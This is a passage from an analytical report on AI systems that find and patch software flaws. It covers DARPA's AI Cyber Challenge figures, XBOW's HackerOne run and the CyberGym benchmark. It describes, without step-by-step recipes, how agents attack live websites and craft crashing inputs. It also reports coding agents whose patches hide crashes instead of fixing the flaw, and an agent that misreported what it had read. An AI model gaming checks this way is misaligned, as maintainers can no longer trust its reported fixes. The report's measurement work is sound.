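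Atlantis also wrote a patch, which makes SQLite check that a value exists before reading it. Atlantis took about 15 minutes to build the program and write, revise and test the patch. SQLite's developers wrote their own fix, which rejects an odd number of options. They first added the same check to two neighbouring functions, then removed it from those two because they already had one.

The bug earned Team Atlanta no points because only planted flaws counted, and the team concedes that human researchers might call it trivial. But the organisers had not planted it, and the team had not known that SQLite would be a target.

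Team Atlanta also tried patching the bug with a plain prompt. It gave two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the crash log, the triggering queries and the faulty function, and both came close to a correct fix. Claude's patch prevented the crash but still let SQLite read past the last option. GPT-4o's patch checked for that but, according to the team, covered only one of the two affected options. A chatbot user could therefore have seen much of this patching ability in 2024, but only after something else had found the crash and the function responsible.

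### The totals and their corrections

DARPA first announced that the final had contained 70 planted flaws and that the systems had found 54 of them, or 77%. The organisers later recounted and found only 63 planted flaws, so the corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) puts the share found at 86%. The systems patched 43 flaws, or 68% of the 63. One passage in the announcement calls this 68% of the vulnerabilities "identified", but 43 of the 54 identified flaws is 80%. DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025) still used the old total of 70 in September.

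These totals count a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it. No single system found 77%, although the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review prepared for governments, credits that figure to one AI agent. Atlantis, which won, submitted valid proofs for 43 different flaws. Even if all 43 had been planted, they would make up 68% of the corrected total, and some were real flaws that had not been planted. Buttercup, the runner-up, submitted valid proofs for 28.

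DARPA presents the 86% as a rise from 37% in the semifinal, where teams found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15, according to the organisers' slides (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*). But the final was a different test. It covered many more projects, and the organisers had fixed several problems with the semifinal. In the 2024 semifinal, teams had to adapt their systems to each project's own arrangements and run them in a restricted environment, and a patch counted only if the same team had proved the flaw. For the final, the organisers adopted OSS-Fuzz's standard format, let teams manage their own cloud machines, held three unscored practice rounds and added the tasks that showed recent changes. They also tested each patch against every team's proofs, so a team could earn points for patching a flaw it had not proved.

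The contestants changed too. DARPA (2024) received nearly 40 systems for the semifinal, which should have raised the joint total because a flaw counted if any one system found it. Only the best seven teams competed in the final, but each had $2 million in prize money and another year to prepare, and better language models came out during that year. Some of the rise is surely progress, but these two numbers are not enough to tell how much.

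### What a find cost

DARPA's announcement also gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task and compares this with bug bounties, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. In their slides, the organisers define the figure as the cost of one successful task, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a set of linked findings. Each of the seven teams could have several successes on a single flaw, so $152 is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw.

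According to Carney's slides, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models. At $152 per success, that implies about 2,360 successes, although the contest had 63 planted flaws. The systems found 54 different planted flaws, so the spending comes to about $6,650 for each one found.

$152 looks low even as a price per success. Zhang and colleagues give each team's number of scored submissions, excluding duplicates, and the share that were correct. These figures imply about 430 correct submissions, including 203 proofs and 99 patches. At that count, each success cost roughly $830. The organisers presumably counted duplicates. One finalist, Lacrosse, malfunctioned and produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw, which alone could account for half of the 2,360.

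The $6,650 overstates the cost of discovery alone, because it also covers the patches, the verdicts and the real flaws found along the way. But it excludes two years of engineering by seven teams. Someone who downloads a finished system does not have to pay for that engineering, so the running cost is the more relevant figure for later users, including attackers. Less than a quarter of the $6,650 was spent on language models.

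### What language models added to fuzzing

The systems combined language models with fuzzers, so the 54 finds do not show what the models contributed. To get a baseline, Zhang and colleagues tried to find the same planted flaws by fuzzing alone. They ran each harness three times, each time on 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it.

The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java, for a total of 34 out of 63. The Java programs often needed input with a more complicated structure, and many of their flaws made a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle poorly. The researchers ran only harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, which favoured the fuzzer. A contestant facing Wireshark had to divide its effort among 47 harnesses. But the fuzzer might have found more flaws with longer runs or better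 starting inputs.

The seven systems together found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. One was in curl, whose harness reads its test data as a series of records, each with a type code, a length, and then that many bytes of content. If a record contains the word "hello", its length is 5, and the next record starts right after the "o". If a fuzzer randomly changes the 5 to 200, the harness reads the following records as part of the text, and the rest of the test becomes useless. A language model can read the harness's code, work out the format, and write a short Python script that produces valid records with the dangerous content in the right place.

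The curl flaw was also hard to find because the program reached the faulty code through a function pointer, an address that it looks up while running, so no line of the source calls the faulty function by name. Some of the systems worked out the connection anyway. Other flaws could be reached only with input that contained compressed data, encoded web addresses or an exact pattern. A fuzzer often gets no signal that such an input is almost right, as with the number 4,312 in GitHub's example.

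Both the fuzzer and all the systems missed seven planted flaws. Triggering one of them, also in curl, required input that was correctly encrypted and then encoded as text, and the models made small errors that added up over the steps. Several others were in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, where one easily triggered hang kept stopping the fuzzers before they could reach deeper flaws.

Fifteen of the 22 flaws that the fuzzer could not reach were in tasks that showed the recent changes. A model given a few hundred changed lines can read all of them and check what each might break. Only seven came from the tasks that covered a whole codebase, although those tasks contained slightly more of the planted flaws. Much of the measured advantage over fuzzing therefore depended on knowing roughly where to look. This restriction matters less in practice because open-source projects publish their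 changes, and attackers can read them as easily as defenders.

The evidence that the language models made the difference is fairly good but indirect. The cleanest test would have been to rerun the systems with the models switched off, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. Three of the systems used little more than standard fuzzing and language models to find flaws, and each found several that the fuzzer had missed. Two others included directed fuzzing, an older method of steering a fuzzer towards chosen code. In the recent-changes tasks, the systems without directed fuzzing also found every flaw that these two found.

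### Seven designs

The finalists mixed fuzzing and language models in very different proportions. The counts below are calculated from the submission figures and accuracy rates reported by Zhang and colleagues, and exclude duplicates.

| System (team) | Score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Total spending | Spent on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 392.8 | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 | $29,400 |
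| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 219.4 | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 | $21,100 |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 210.7 | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 | $11,500 |
| FuzzingBrain (All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain) | 153.7 | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 | $12,200 |
| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 135.9 | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 | $2,900 |
| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 105.0 | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 | $1,100 |
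| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 9.6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 | $600 |

The proofs appear to cover real flaws as well as planted ones. The fourth-placed team's report, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, lists six zero-days among the 28 vulnerabilities the team found.

Atlantis ran three flaw-finding systems side by side, one for C, one for Java and one for both. The systems shared promising inputs, but Team Atlanta built them differently so that a fault in one would not stop the others. The C system, for example, relied mostly on a heavily modified fuzzer, while the system for both languages made much more use of language models. For repairs, Atlantis had eight patching agents and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed its checks. It required a proof before it would write a patch, so it missed some chances but kept its accuracy high.

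Buttercup's builders divided the work into fixed steps and used language models only where older tools fell short. They avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they expected mid-range ones to be good enough once a problem was broken into small pieces. A model wrote test inputs for standard fuzzers. Four agents then handled each repair in turn: one looked for the cause, one chose a strategy, one wrote the patch, and one studied any failure and advised on the next attempt.

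RoboDuck gave language models the most freedom. It started with suspected flaws, while the other systems mostly started with crashes. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes how static analysis tools produced thousands of possible flaws and RoboDuck's agents sifted them by reasoning about the code. Other agents then tried to trigger the most promising ones. If they failed, RoboDuck could still submit a patch after 45 minutes, without proof of the flaw. Three such patches were correct. But more than two-thirds of RoboDuck's scored patches were wrong, and it lost 16 points to the accuracy penalty. Without the penalties, it would have finished second.

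One of the smallest teams built FuzzingBrain, and AI wrote over 90% of its code. The system ran ordinary fuzzers alongside 23 scripts, each prompting a language model to look for or repair flaws in a slightly different way. Artiphishell, by contrast, had 53 components covering almost every known technique. One of them used a language model to add notes to a program's code that directed the fuzzer to internal states worth exploring. Lacrosse coordinated fuzzers and several language models from a central machine.

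BugBuster is the most instructive entry for judging what language models can find. It relied on fuzzing and older program analysis, and used models only for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs. Less than 3% of its spending went to models. Yet it proved 41 flaws, almost as many as Atlantis. Its sixth-place finish understates how well it did at discovery, because a bug in how it submitted patches lost it most of its patching points.

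### Reliability decided the ranking

Atlantis scored nearly 80% more than Buttercup, mostly because it kept working. Buttercup and RoboDuck did well early on, but both largely stopped scoring around the middle of the contest. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Wireshark was the cause. Building it produced 47 harnesses of about 21 gigabytes each, almost a terabyte, and a system that did not manage its disk space could crash. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Atlantis also failed, without reporting an error, on every task from Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files.

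Teams also lost points to smaller mismatches. One planted flaw in systemd crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but some systems ran it only once, detected no crash and discarded a valid answer.

One line of code in Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, prevented it from patching any file with "fuzz" in its path, because such files are normally harnesses. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the test projects, so Atlantis would not have patched anything in them. The team fixed the line in time, and later learned that the projects in the final did not use the prefix.

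Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system which reliably combined plain fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which design is best at finding flaws. A person running one of these systems on a single project could restart it after a crash, so reliability would matter less than it did in the contest, where the systems ran for a week without human help.

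### Patches that passed the tests

Confirming a flaw is easier than confirming a repair, because a sanitizer can show that a crash is real but no tool can show that a repaired program still does everything it should. To check a patch, the finalists typically rebuilt the program, reran the crashing input and ran the project's own tests. Team Atlanta calls a patch that passes only "likely correct". An agent can hide the crash without fixing the flaw, for example by wrapping a Java program in code that catches every error.

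Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens with two agents in the laboratory. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and the other was a simple patching agent taken from Atlantis. The researchers gave each agent the crashing input and the sanitizer's report for each of the 63 flaws, then had two experts review the patches that passed all the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of the simpler agent's 57 (46%).

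Some of these patches left the underlying bug in place. For example, an agent might limit the number of rounds in an endless loop without fixing the mistake that kept it going. Other patches introduced new errors. One for the image library libavif stopped the crash but gave the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Another, for a library that unpacks archives, rewrote links between files when it only needed to check that they were safe.

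The best complete systems did better than the two laboratory agents. About 16% of Atlantis's scored patches and 21% of Buttercup's were wrong. These shares are not strictly comparable with the laboratory ones because the finalists chose what to submit. All 11 of Artiphishell's patches were correct. It fuzzed each patched program for five more minutes before submitting, but it submitted very few patches. FuzzingBrain did worst, with more than three-quarters of its patches wrong, mostly in bursts on one or two tasks.

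At these error rates, maintainers still have to review every patch the systems produce. Attackers do not need patches, so the errors limit the systems' usefulness for defence but not for attack.

### What planted flaws can measure

The planted flaws provided the failure counts that Google's case reports lacked and let the organisers compare all seven systems on the same software. Models could also rely less on their training than Gemini 1.5 Pro did with SQLite because, according to DARPA, no person or language model had seen the planted flaws before. That is mostly true, but the organisers modelled many of them on old vulnerabilities, and a few of the 63 were real flaws that turned up while they were preparing the tasks.

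The 86% does not apply to ordinary software, because the organisers chose which flaws to plant. They gave the systems harnesses that could reach every flaw. In the tasks about recent changes, the changes that contained a planted flaw were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while those without one ran from about 3,200 lines to over a million. Some flaws were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in a hacking contest, and the patcher only had to delete them. The organisers made most of the flaws in Wireshark, systemd and the proxy program Shadowsocks easy to find because they wanted to test patching. Flaws that have survived years of review and fuzzing are likely to be harder to find, and no one has a list of them to test against.

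Every team found at least one real flaw during the final. DARPA counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java. The maintainers had found and fixed one of the 18 in parallel. Zhang and colleagues list 25 across ten projects, ten in C and 15 in Java. The counts may differ because Zhang and colleagues worked later and from the full database, and because deciding which crashes come from the same flaw involves some judgement.

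So the systems could also find flaws that the organisers had not planted. But most of the Java flaws on the longer list make a program run out of memory or fill up the space it uses to track function calls, and an attacker can rarely use them to do more than crash it. Several of the C flaws are integer overflows that a sanitizer reports but that may do no visible harm. A few flaws look more serious, including writes or reads outside a buffer in curl and Wireshark.

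### The systems after the contest

DARPA required all seven finalists to publish their systems as open-source software. It also set aside $1.4 million in further prizes, up to $200,000 per team, for using the technology in critical infrastructure software. Team Atlanta gave half of its $4 million prize to a Georgia Tech laboratory to continue the research and run Atlantis on open-source projects.

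*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven published systems more than half a year after the contest and found them largely unusable outside their original teams. The teams had built them for the contest's cloud service, which no longer existed. Atlantis needed over 20 cloud machines and more than 40 terabytes of storage. Each team had also written its own tools for tracking spending and testing patches, and nobody could combine a good fuzzer from one system with a good patcher from another.

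This verdict seems harsh on the teams that had released versions of their systems for a single computer. For example, Trail of Bits (2025) offers a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop. Chin and colleagues, most of them from the Georgia Tech group behind Atlantis, were also presenting their own remedy, a framework that lets such systems run on one machine and share their results.

The researchers moved Atlantis's three flaw-finding systems into the framework, and each took between one and a little over four days of work to move. They then ran Atlantis on eight projects from OSS-Fuzz, giving each project 24 hours, 16 processor cores and a $50 budget for language models. Atlantis found ten previously unknown bugs, three of which the researchers rate as high severity. When they wrote, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one and not yet responded to the other six.

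The language models cost at most $400, or $40 per bug, not counting computing and the researchers' time. The $6,650 from the final therefore seems to reflect the contest's conditions, since teams had large budgets and every reason to spend them. However, the trial is small, and Chin and colleagues do not report what a plain fuzzer would have found in the same projects with the same computing power. The framework also works only on projects that already have a harness.

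Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a trial of ten combinations of ready-made coding agents and language models on 63 crashes from the final. Such agents were already competitive in 2025. In the laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws, two more than the specialised agent from Atlantis, for about $120 in model fees. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems than the finalists', but think fuzzers and other conventional tools will still be needed to catch the models' mistakes.

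## A ranking on live websites: XBOW on HackerOne

The finalists in DARPA's contest had source code and ready-made harnesses, and most of the flaws they looked for were planted. XBOW, an agent built by a company of the same name, searched live websites without access to their source code, and the organisations that ran the websites judged its reports. In June 2025, XBOW took first place in the US ranking on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. The significance of that ranking depends on how HackerOne awards points.

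### How HackerOne ranks hackers

HackerOne ranks hackers by reputation, a running total of points. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a report earns 7 points when the organisation marks it "triaged" (accepted as a real flaw) or "resolved" (dealt with). If the organisation also pays a bounty, the hacker gains another 10 to 50 points, depending on how the payment compares with that organisation's average. A report marked "informative", which the organisation sees no need to act on, earns nothing. A "not applicable" report loses the hacker 5 points, but a hacker who withdraws such a report loses none.

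These rules reward volume. A report that wins an exceptionally large bounty earns 57 points, while eight accepted reports with no bounty earn 56. A hacker who finds small flaws quickly can therefore overtake one who spends weeks on a serious flaw. HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* acknowledges that the points sometimes let quantity obscure quality. It introduces two averages to correct for this, Signal (points per report) and Impact (points per bounty), but neither determines the order of the main ranking.

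XBOW's first place was on HackerOne's US list for the second quarter of 2025, as a reader pointed out in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces. Visitors can view the ranking for a quarter, a year or all time, and for a single country. A country's list includes only hackers who have chosen that country in their profiles, according to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*. About 15% of HackerOne's members are in the US, according to its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025).

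### Choosing websites to attack

XBOW had been climbing the ranking for some time. In *Welcome, Hackbots*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins quotes the company as saying it had submitted 65 reports since September 2024, 20 of them critical, and had reached 11th place in the US. HackerOne calls such agents hackbots.

XBOW needed more targets than its staff could pick by hand. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company chose them. Each programme on HackerOne publishes a scope, which lists the sites outsiders may test, and a policy on how they may test them. Language models read these documents, and people corrected the results. Even so, one programme removed XBOW because its policy barred automatic scanners.

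The company then looked for more addresses belonging to the same organisations and scored every site. The score took into account whether a site had a login form, how many of its pages the agent could reach, what technology it ran on, and whether a firewall protected it. Large organisations often keep many near-identical copies of a site for testing, and a flaw in one copy is likely to be in the others. XBOW automatically compared the sites' text and screenshots and grouped those that matched, so the agent did not spend time on copies.

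The agent then tested the selected sites much as an outside attacker would, by sending requests and studying the responses. This is harder than working from source code. Agents find more when they can read the code, according to *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference by Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on AI at XBOW.

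### Why XBOW does not trust a model's word

Dolan-Gavitt used a medical example to explain why a model's opinion that a flaw exists is weak evidence. Suppose a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. But 1% of the 999,900 healthy people also test positive, giving 9,999 false alarms. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

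Vulnerabilities are rare too, since most of what an agent tries on a website does no harm. A model that judged 99% of its attempts correctly could still produce mostly false reports. Letting the model run commands is not enough to solve this. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, an agent reported reading a password file on the target's server, but because of a quoting mistake in its command, it had read the file on its own machine.

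XBOW therefore asks the agent for evidence, which a separate program called a validator checks. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser as if it came from the website, the agent has to supply a web address that triggers the flaw. The validator opens that address in a real browser and checks that a pop-up with the right message appears on the right site. For SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send their own commands to a site's database, the agent supplies two requests that should make the database wait, one for one second and the other for five. The validator sends both and measures how long each response takes.

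Validators check for some website flaws much as a sanitizer checks for memory errors. In these examples, ordinary code does the checking, though XBOW says some of its validators also use a language model.

The most reliable check is a canary, a random string hidden where no outsider should be able to read it. An agent that returns the string must have got past the site's defences, because it could not have guessed the string. But XBOW could not plant canaries on other companies' servers. For flaws such as those that let an attacker read a server's files, validators that work without the owner's help have to rely on less conclusive evidence, and Dolan-Gavitt expects somewhat more false positives from them.

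XBOW could use canaries on software that it ran itself. It started with about 25 million entries on Docker Hub, where developers share ready-to-run programs, and picked out likely web applications. It then planted canaries in them and attacked each one 100 times for each type of flaw. By August 2025 the company had reported 174 vulnerabilities from this trial and had a backlog of about 650 more issues. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them the reports.

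Validators also have weaknesses. An agent that tries many inputs may find one that passes the check without attacking the site. One early validator accepted addresses that began with "javascript:", which tell the browser to run a script directly, so the pop-up appeared even though the site had no flaw. Validators also can't easily distinguish a flaw from behavior the site's owner intended. Many home storage devices are designed to let their users read any file, so a canary in such a file would raise a false alarm. Dolan-Gavitt lists faulty access rules among the flaws that are hardest to check automatically. XBOW's agent found a way around the permission checks in Redmine, a project management program, but only after people had placed canaries by hand.

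### What became of nearly 1,060 reports

XBOW published its record when it announced that it had reached first place. It had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The table lists the company's counts alongside the points they would earn under HackerOne's current rules.

| Status in June 2025 | Reports | Points per report |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 7, plus any bounty points |
| Triaged | 303 | 7, plus any bounty points |
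| New | 33 | none yet |
| Pending review | 125 | none yet |
| Duplicate | 208 | between −5 and 2 |
| Informative | 209 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 36 | −5, or 0 if XBOW withdrew it |

Excluding new and pending reports, 886 had received a decision. Of these, 433 were resolved or triaged, so programmes had accepted about 49% as valid and new. At 7 points each, those reports would be worth 3,031 points before any bounties. The other 453 would have lost XBOW fairly few points, since informative reports lose none and XBOW's own staff had withdrawn most of the 36 that were not applicable.

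Many of the unsuccessful reports probably described real flaws. A duplicate usually means that someone else reported the same flaw first. XBOW says that many of the reports marked informative concerned things a programme's policy excluded, such as flaws in another company's software. If all the duplicates were real, false alarms would make up between 4% of the decided reports, counting only those marked not applicable, and 28%, counting the informative ones as well. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, put the system's false-positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw.

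In the same post, the company also claimed that it had reported "thousands" of validated vulnerabilities and that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue. Its own counts contradict both claims. It had submitted about 1,060 reports, of which 158 still had no verdict and another 245 had been classed as informative or not applicable.

The severity figures are also hard to interpret. XBOW says programme owners rated its submissions from the previous 90 days as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These 885 ratings are more than twice the number of accepted reports, so at least 452 were for reports that programmes had not accepted. The post does not show how many of the 54 critical ratings were for unaccepted reports.

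The 130 resolved reports, about one in eight of the total, are the strongest evidence because an organisation had dealt with each problem. Most of the 303 triaged reports had gone to programmes that pay nothing, and those programmes had acknowledged the flaws but not yet fixed them.

HackerOne's own figures broadly confirm that about half of XBOW's reports were valid, although they cover all hackbots together. In the year to June 2025, 49% of hackbot reports were valid, according to its annual report. Williams, in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, puts the number of submissions at more than 1,100, and over 560 were valid, according to a HackerOne press release (2025). Six hackbots sent in reports that year, according to Expert Insights' *HackerOne*, but XBOW's nearly 1,060 must account for most of the total. Hackbots submitted fewer than 1% of the 84,900 valid reports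 HackerOne received that year.

HackerOne's report also mentions a 210% rise in "valid AI reports", meaning reports of flaws in AI products, whether a person or an AI system found them.

### The people involved

XBOW describes its agent as fully autonomous and says it needs no human input. That is a fair description of the middle of the process, but at the start people helped decide which sites the agent would attack, and de Moor says an operator may also give it login details. Engineers also stepped in, treating a task that took more than 100 attempts as a sign that the system needed adjusting.

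HackerOne's February 2025 rules required a human expert to investigate and confirm every flaw before a hackbot's operator reported it, so XBOW's security team reviewed each finding. XBOW has not said how many findings the reviewers rejected. As with Big Sleep's twenty reports, readers see only the findings that passed human review, so the 49% describes the agent and its reviewers together. The reviewers did not catch everything, since the team later withdrew some reports itself.

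The finds are still real, but the record does not show how well the agent would have done if it had submitted its reports unchecked.

### Was first place worth much?

Critics mainly doubted that the flaws were hard to find. Prins told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in "business impact". He put XBOW's score at around 17 out of 50. Under HackerOne's rules, a bounty a little below a programme's average earns 15 points and one above it earns 25, so XBOW's typical paid finding was fairly ordinary. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said that the flaws such agents find vary widely in impact but are all easy to test for and confirm with software.

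The types of flaw support Ellis's point. Williams reports that 78% of valid hackbot findings were cross-site scripting. It made up only about 16% of all valid reports on HackerOne that year. The flaw is very common, as Dolan-Gavitt pointed out in the Hacker News discussion, but that alone can't explain the difference. Hackbots probably found more of it partly because it is easy to check. In the Docker Hub trial, where XBOW could plant canaries, cross-site scripting's share was closer to half.

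De Moor rejected the suggestion that XBOW found only simple flaws and promised to publish harder examples. The company had already announced one, a cross-site scripting flaw in GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product that employees use to connect to their company's network. Over 2,000 systems were running the affected software. A common type of flaw can matter a great deal depending on where it is, and attackers have no reason to prefer difficult ones. One commenter in the discussion called first place a marketing gimmick but still thought the result important, because few skilled people want to spend time on easy flaws and somebody has to find them.

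A related complaint was that XBOW had avoided competition by working on unpaid programmes. Skilled hackers who live on bounties have little reason to look there, so easy flaws may survive longer. XBOW's own statement about its triaged reports confirms that many came from unpaid programmes. A reader of its HackerOne profile counted 22 valid reports out of 24 closed at Walt Disney, which pays no bounties, but 3 out of 43 at AT&T, which pays up to $5,000. Dolan-Gavitt replied that programmes' rules explained many of the rejections, and another commenter noted that AT&T's rules exclude more than Disney's. Two programmes are too few to settle the matter. The complaint weakens the comparison with human hackers, but the unpaid sites were live and had real users, and an attacker would not care whether they offered a bounty.

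Others objected that XBOW won by making huge numbers of cheap attempts. It could test thousands of sites at once, which no individual can do, and Prins pointed out that a company with investors and several employees was competing against single people. TechSpot puts XBOW's funding at more than $117 million. The ranking was therefore lopsided as a contest of skill. To an attacker, though, failed attempts matter mainly for what they cost. De Moor admitted that XBOW cost more to run than it had earned in bounties, so in mid-2025 this was still a poor way to earn a living.

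XBOW also had a product to sell, and its announcement ends by inviting companies to ask for a demonstration. But the organisations that accepted the 433 reports had no evident stake in XBOW's success, so the record is more persuasive than a company's test of its own tool. HackerOne is less neutral, because it sells AI tools for sorting reports and has encouraged its customers to allow hackbots.

A ranking in a live market can therefore show that an agent produced reports that strangers found useful, on sites nobody had prepared for it, but not how often the agent failed. XBOW has not published how many sites it attacked, and nobody knows how many flaws it missed on them. A hacker's rank also depends on who else is competing that quarter and how much they care about points.

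### After XBOW stopped competing

On 18 August 2025 XBOW announced that it would no longer try to climb the ranking. Nico Waisman, the company's head of security, wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025) that the system had just reached first place worldwide for the second quarter and had proved that an AI could match human hackers. He said XBOW would now concentrate on testing customers' software before release and would use HackerOne only to try out experimental features. The losses de Moor had described may have made that decision easier.

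Waisman did not say which worldwide list XBOW had topped. By then there was more than one, and first place among companies would be a much smaller achievement than first place among everyone. After users complained about the competition, HackerOne had announced on 5 August that it would rank individuals separately from companies and other groups. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* presents the change as a way to make individual contributions easier to see.

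Other companies' agents have since climbed the business list. FireCompass, a security company, says its agent ranked third in the US for the second quarter of 2026. It also says that on 17 July the agent was ahead of XBOW in points from high and critical flaws for the new quarter, which was then less than three weeks old. The lists covered only businesses testing web applications. FireCompass puts the cost at about $5,000 a month. If that is right, a small firm could afford a high ranking within a year of XBOW's loss-making run.

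The agents still needed a lot of engineering around the model. PentesterLab (2026) describes a bug-bounty hackbot whose builders spent most of their effort on choosing targets, logging in, keeping the agent going and challenging its findings. It also describes an autonomous agent that was tested on phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses, and ran for almost 12 hours but missed a flaw the tester already knew about.

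By then most AI-assisted reports came from individuals with ordinary tools. *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026), by Tony Lee, who runs HackerOne's operations, dates the change on the platform to February 2026, when more advanced models came out and the number of reports more than doubled. It labels January 2026 part of a "human-only" era. The label overlooks XBOW and the many hackers who already used AI, but it suggests how little the agents of 2025 had affected the platform's workload. HackerOne received more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, and 130% more than a year before. A separate bounty programme for the website software WordPress saw a similar shift. According to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of reports whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% in late 2025 to about 66% in spring 2026.

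It is less clear how many of the extra reports were valid. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity* that reports had risen 76% in a year and the share of valid ones had held steady. But HackerOne (2026) counts 92,194 valid reports between July 2025 and June 2026, only 9% more than in the year before. Timing must explain part of the gap, because the surge covered only the last five months and programmes may not have judged the newest reports yet. Still, Lee wrote in November that the ratio of useful reports to noise was improving, which suggests that it had worsened earlier.

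HackerOne tightened its rules in response. Since 11 May 2026, its *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) have required companies to identify themselves and use labelled accounts. Companies also need written permission to use HackerOne's name in publicity, so XBOW would need permission to repeat its 2025 announcement. Individual programmes also set their own limits. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), published by the makers of another hacking agent, searched the policies of 590 programmes for words such as "automated" and "scanner". About 22% banned automation, a third discouraged or restricted it, 44% did not mention it, and two programmes expressly allowed it. A word search will misread some policies, but any such agent evidently risks being removed from a programme, as XBOW was in 2025.

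HackerOne now requires people to prove their identity before they can submit to a paid programme. It also uses its own agents to close reports that are clearly spam, duplicates or inconsequential. Lee says these agents handle nearly half of all incoming reports, and that a person reviews a closed report if its author objects.

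## Benchmarks and trials against human testers: how fast the ability grew

Big Sleep, the finalists in DARPA's contest and XBOW worked on different software under different rules, so comparing their results can't show how fast the ability grew. Even DARPA changed its test between the semifinal and the final. To measure growth, evaluators have to give successive models the same test. Several groups now do this, but their tests have often become too easy within a year or so.

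### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 memory flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 projects, including OpenSSL, curl and FFmpeg. For each flaw, an agent receives the project's code from just before the fix (typically about 390,000 lines), a description of the flaw (typically 24 words), and a compiled copy of the program to experiment on. The agent must produce an input that triggers the flaw. An earlier study cited in the paper found that human experts need about five hours to do this from a public report.

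One task involved a flaw in a function that reads MNG image files, triggered when a certain block in the file was shorter than five bytes. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 searched the code for the function, worked out the block's layout, and found a sample image among the project's tests. It then wrote a file with a block that short, but the program ran normally. When the agent added one zero byte, the sanitizer stopped the program.

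The input passes automatic grading if it crashes the version before the developers' fix but not the version after it. CyberGym mainly tests whether an agent can produce a proof of vulnerability for a suspected flaw, because the description already gives much of what the agent would otherwise have to find. GPT-4.1 solved 9.4% of the tasks with the descriptions and 3.5% without them.

When the benchmark came out in June 2025, the best models solved between 12% and 18% of its 1,507 tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 180 (11.9%), and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9%. GPT-5, released that August, solved 22.0% of a sample of 300 tasks. Most successes were on simpler tasks. Agents succeeded only about 10% of the time on flaws whose known triggering input was longer than 100 bytes, which made up about two-thirds of the total.

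A year later, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, called CyberGym "essentially saturated", meaning that it can no longer separate the best models. Epoch AI reports a score of 74% for Claude Opus 4.6 and a score close to the maximum for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected companies in April 2026. The maximum is below 100% because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw.

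Part of the rise may come from larger budgets. GPT-5 scored 22.0% when allowed to reason at length but only 7.7% with minimal reasoning. The main 2025 runs cost about $2 per task and stopped after 100 steps. Later scores come from a public leaderboard and developers' own reports, and those runs may have used different budgets.

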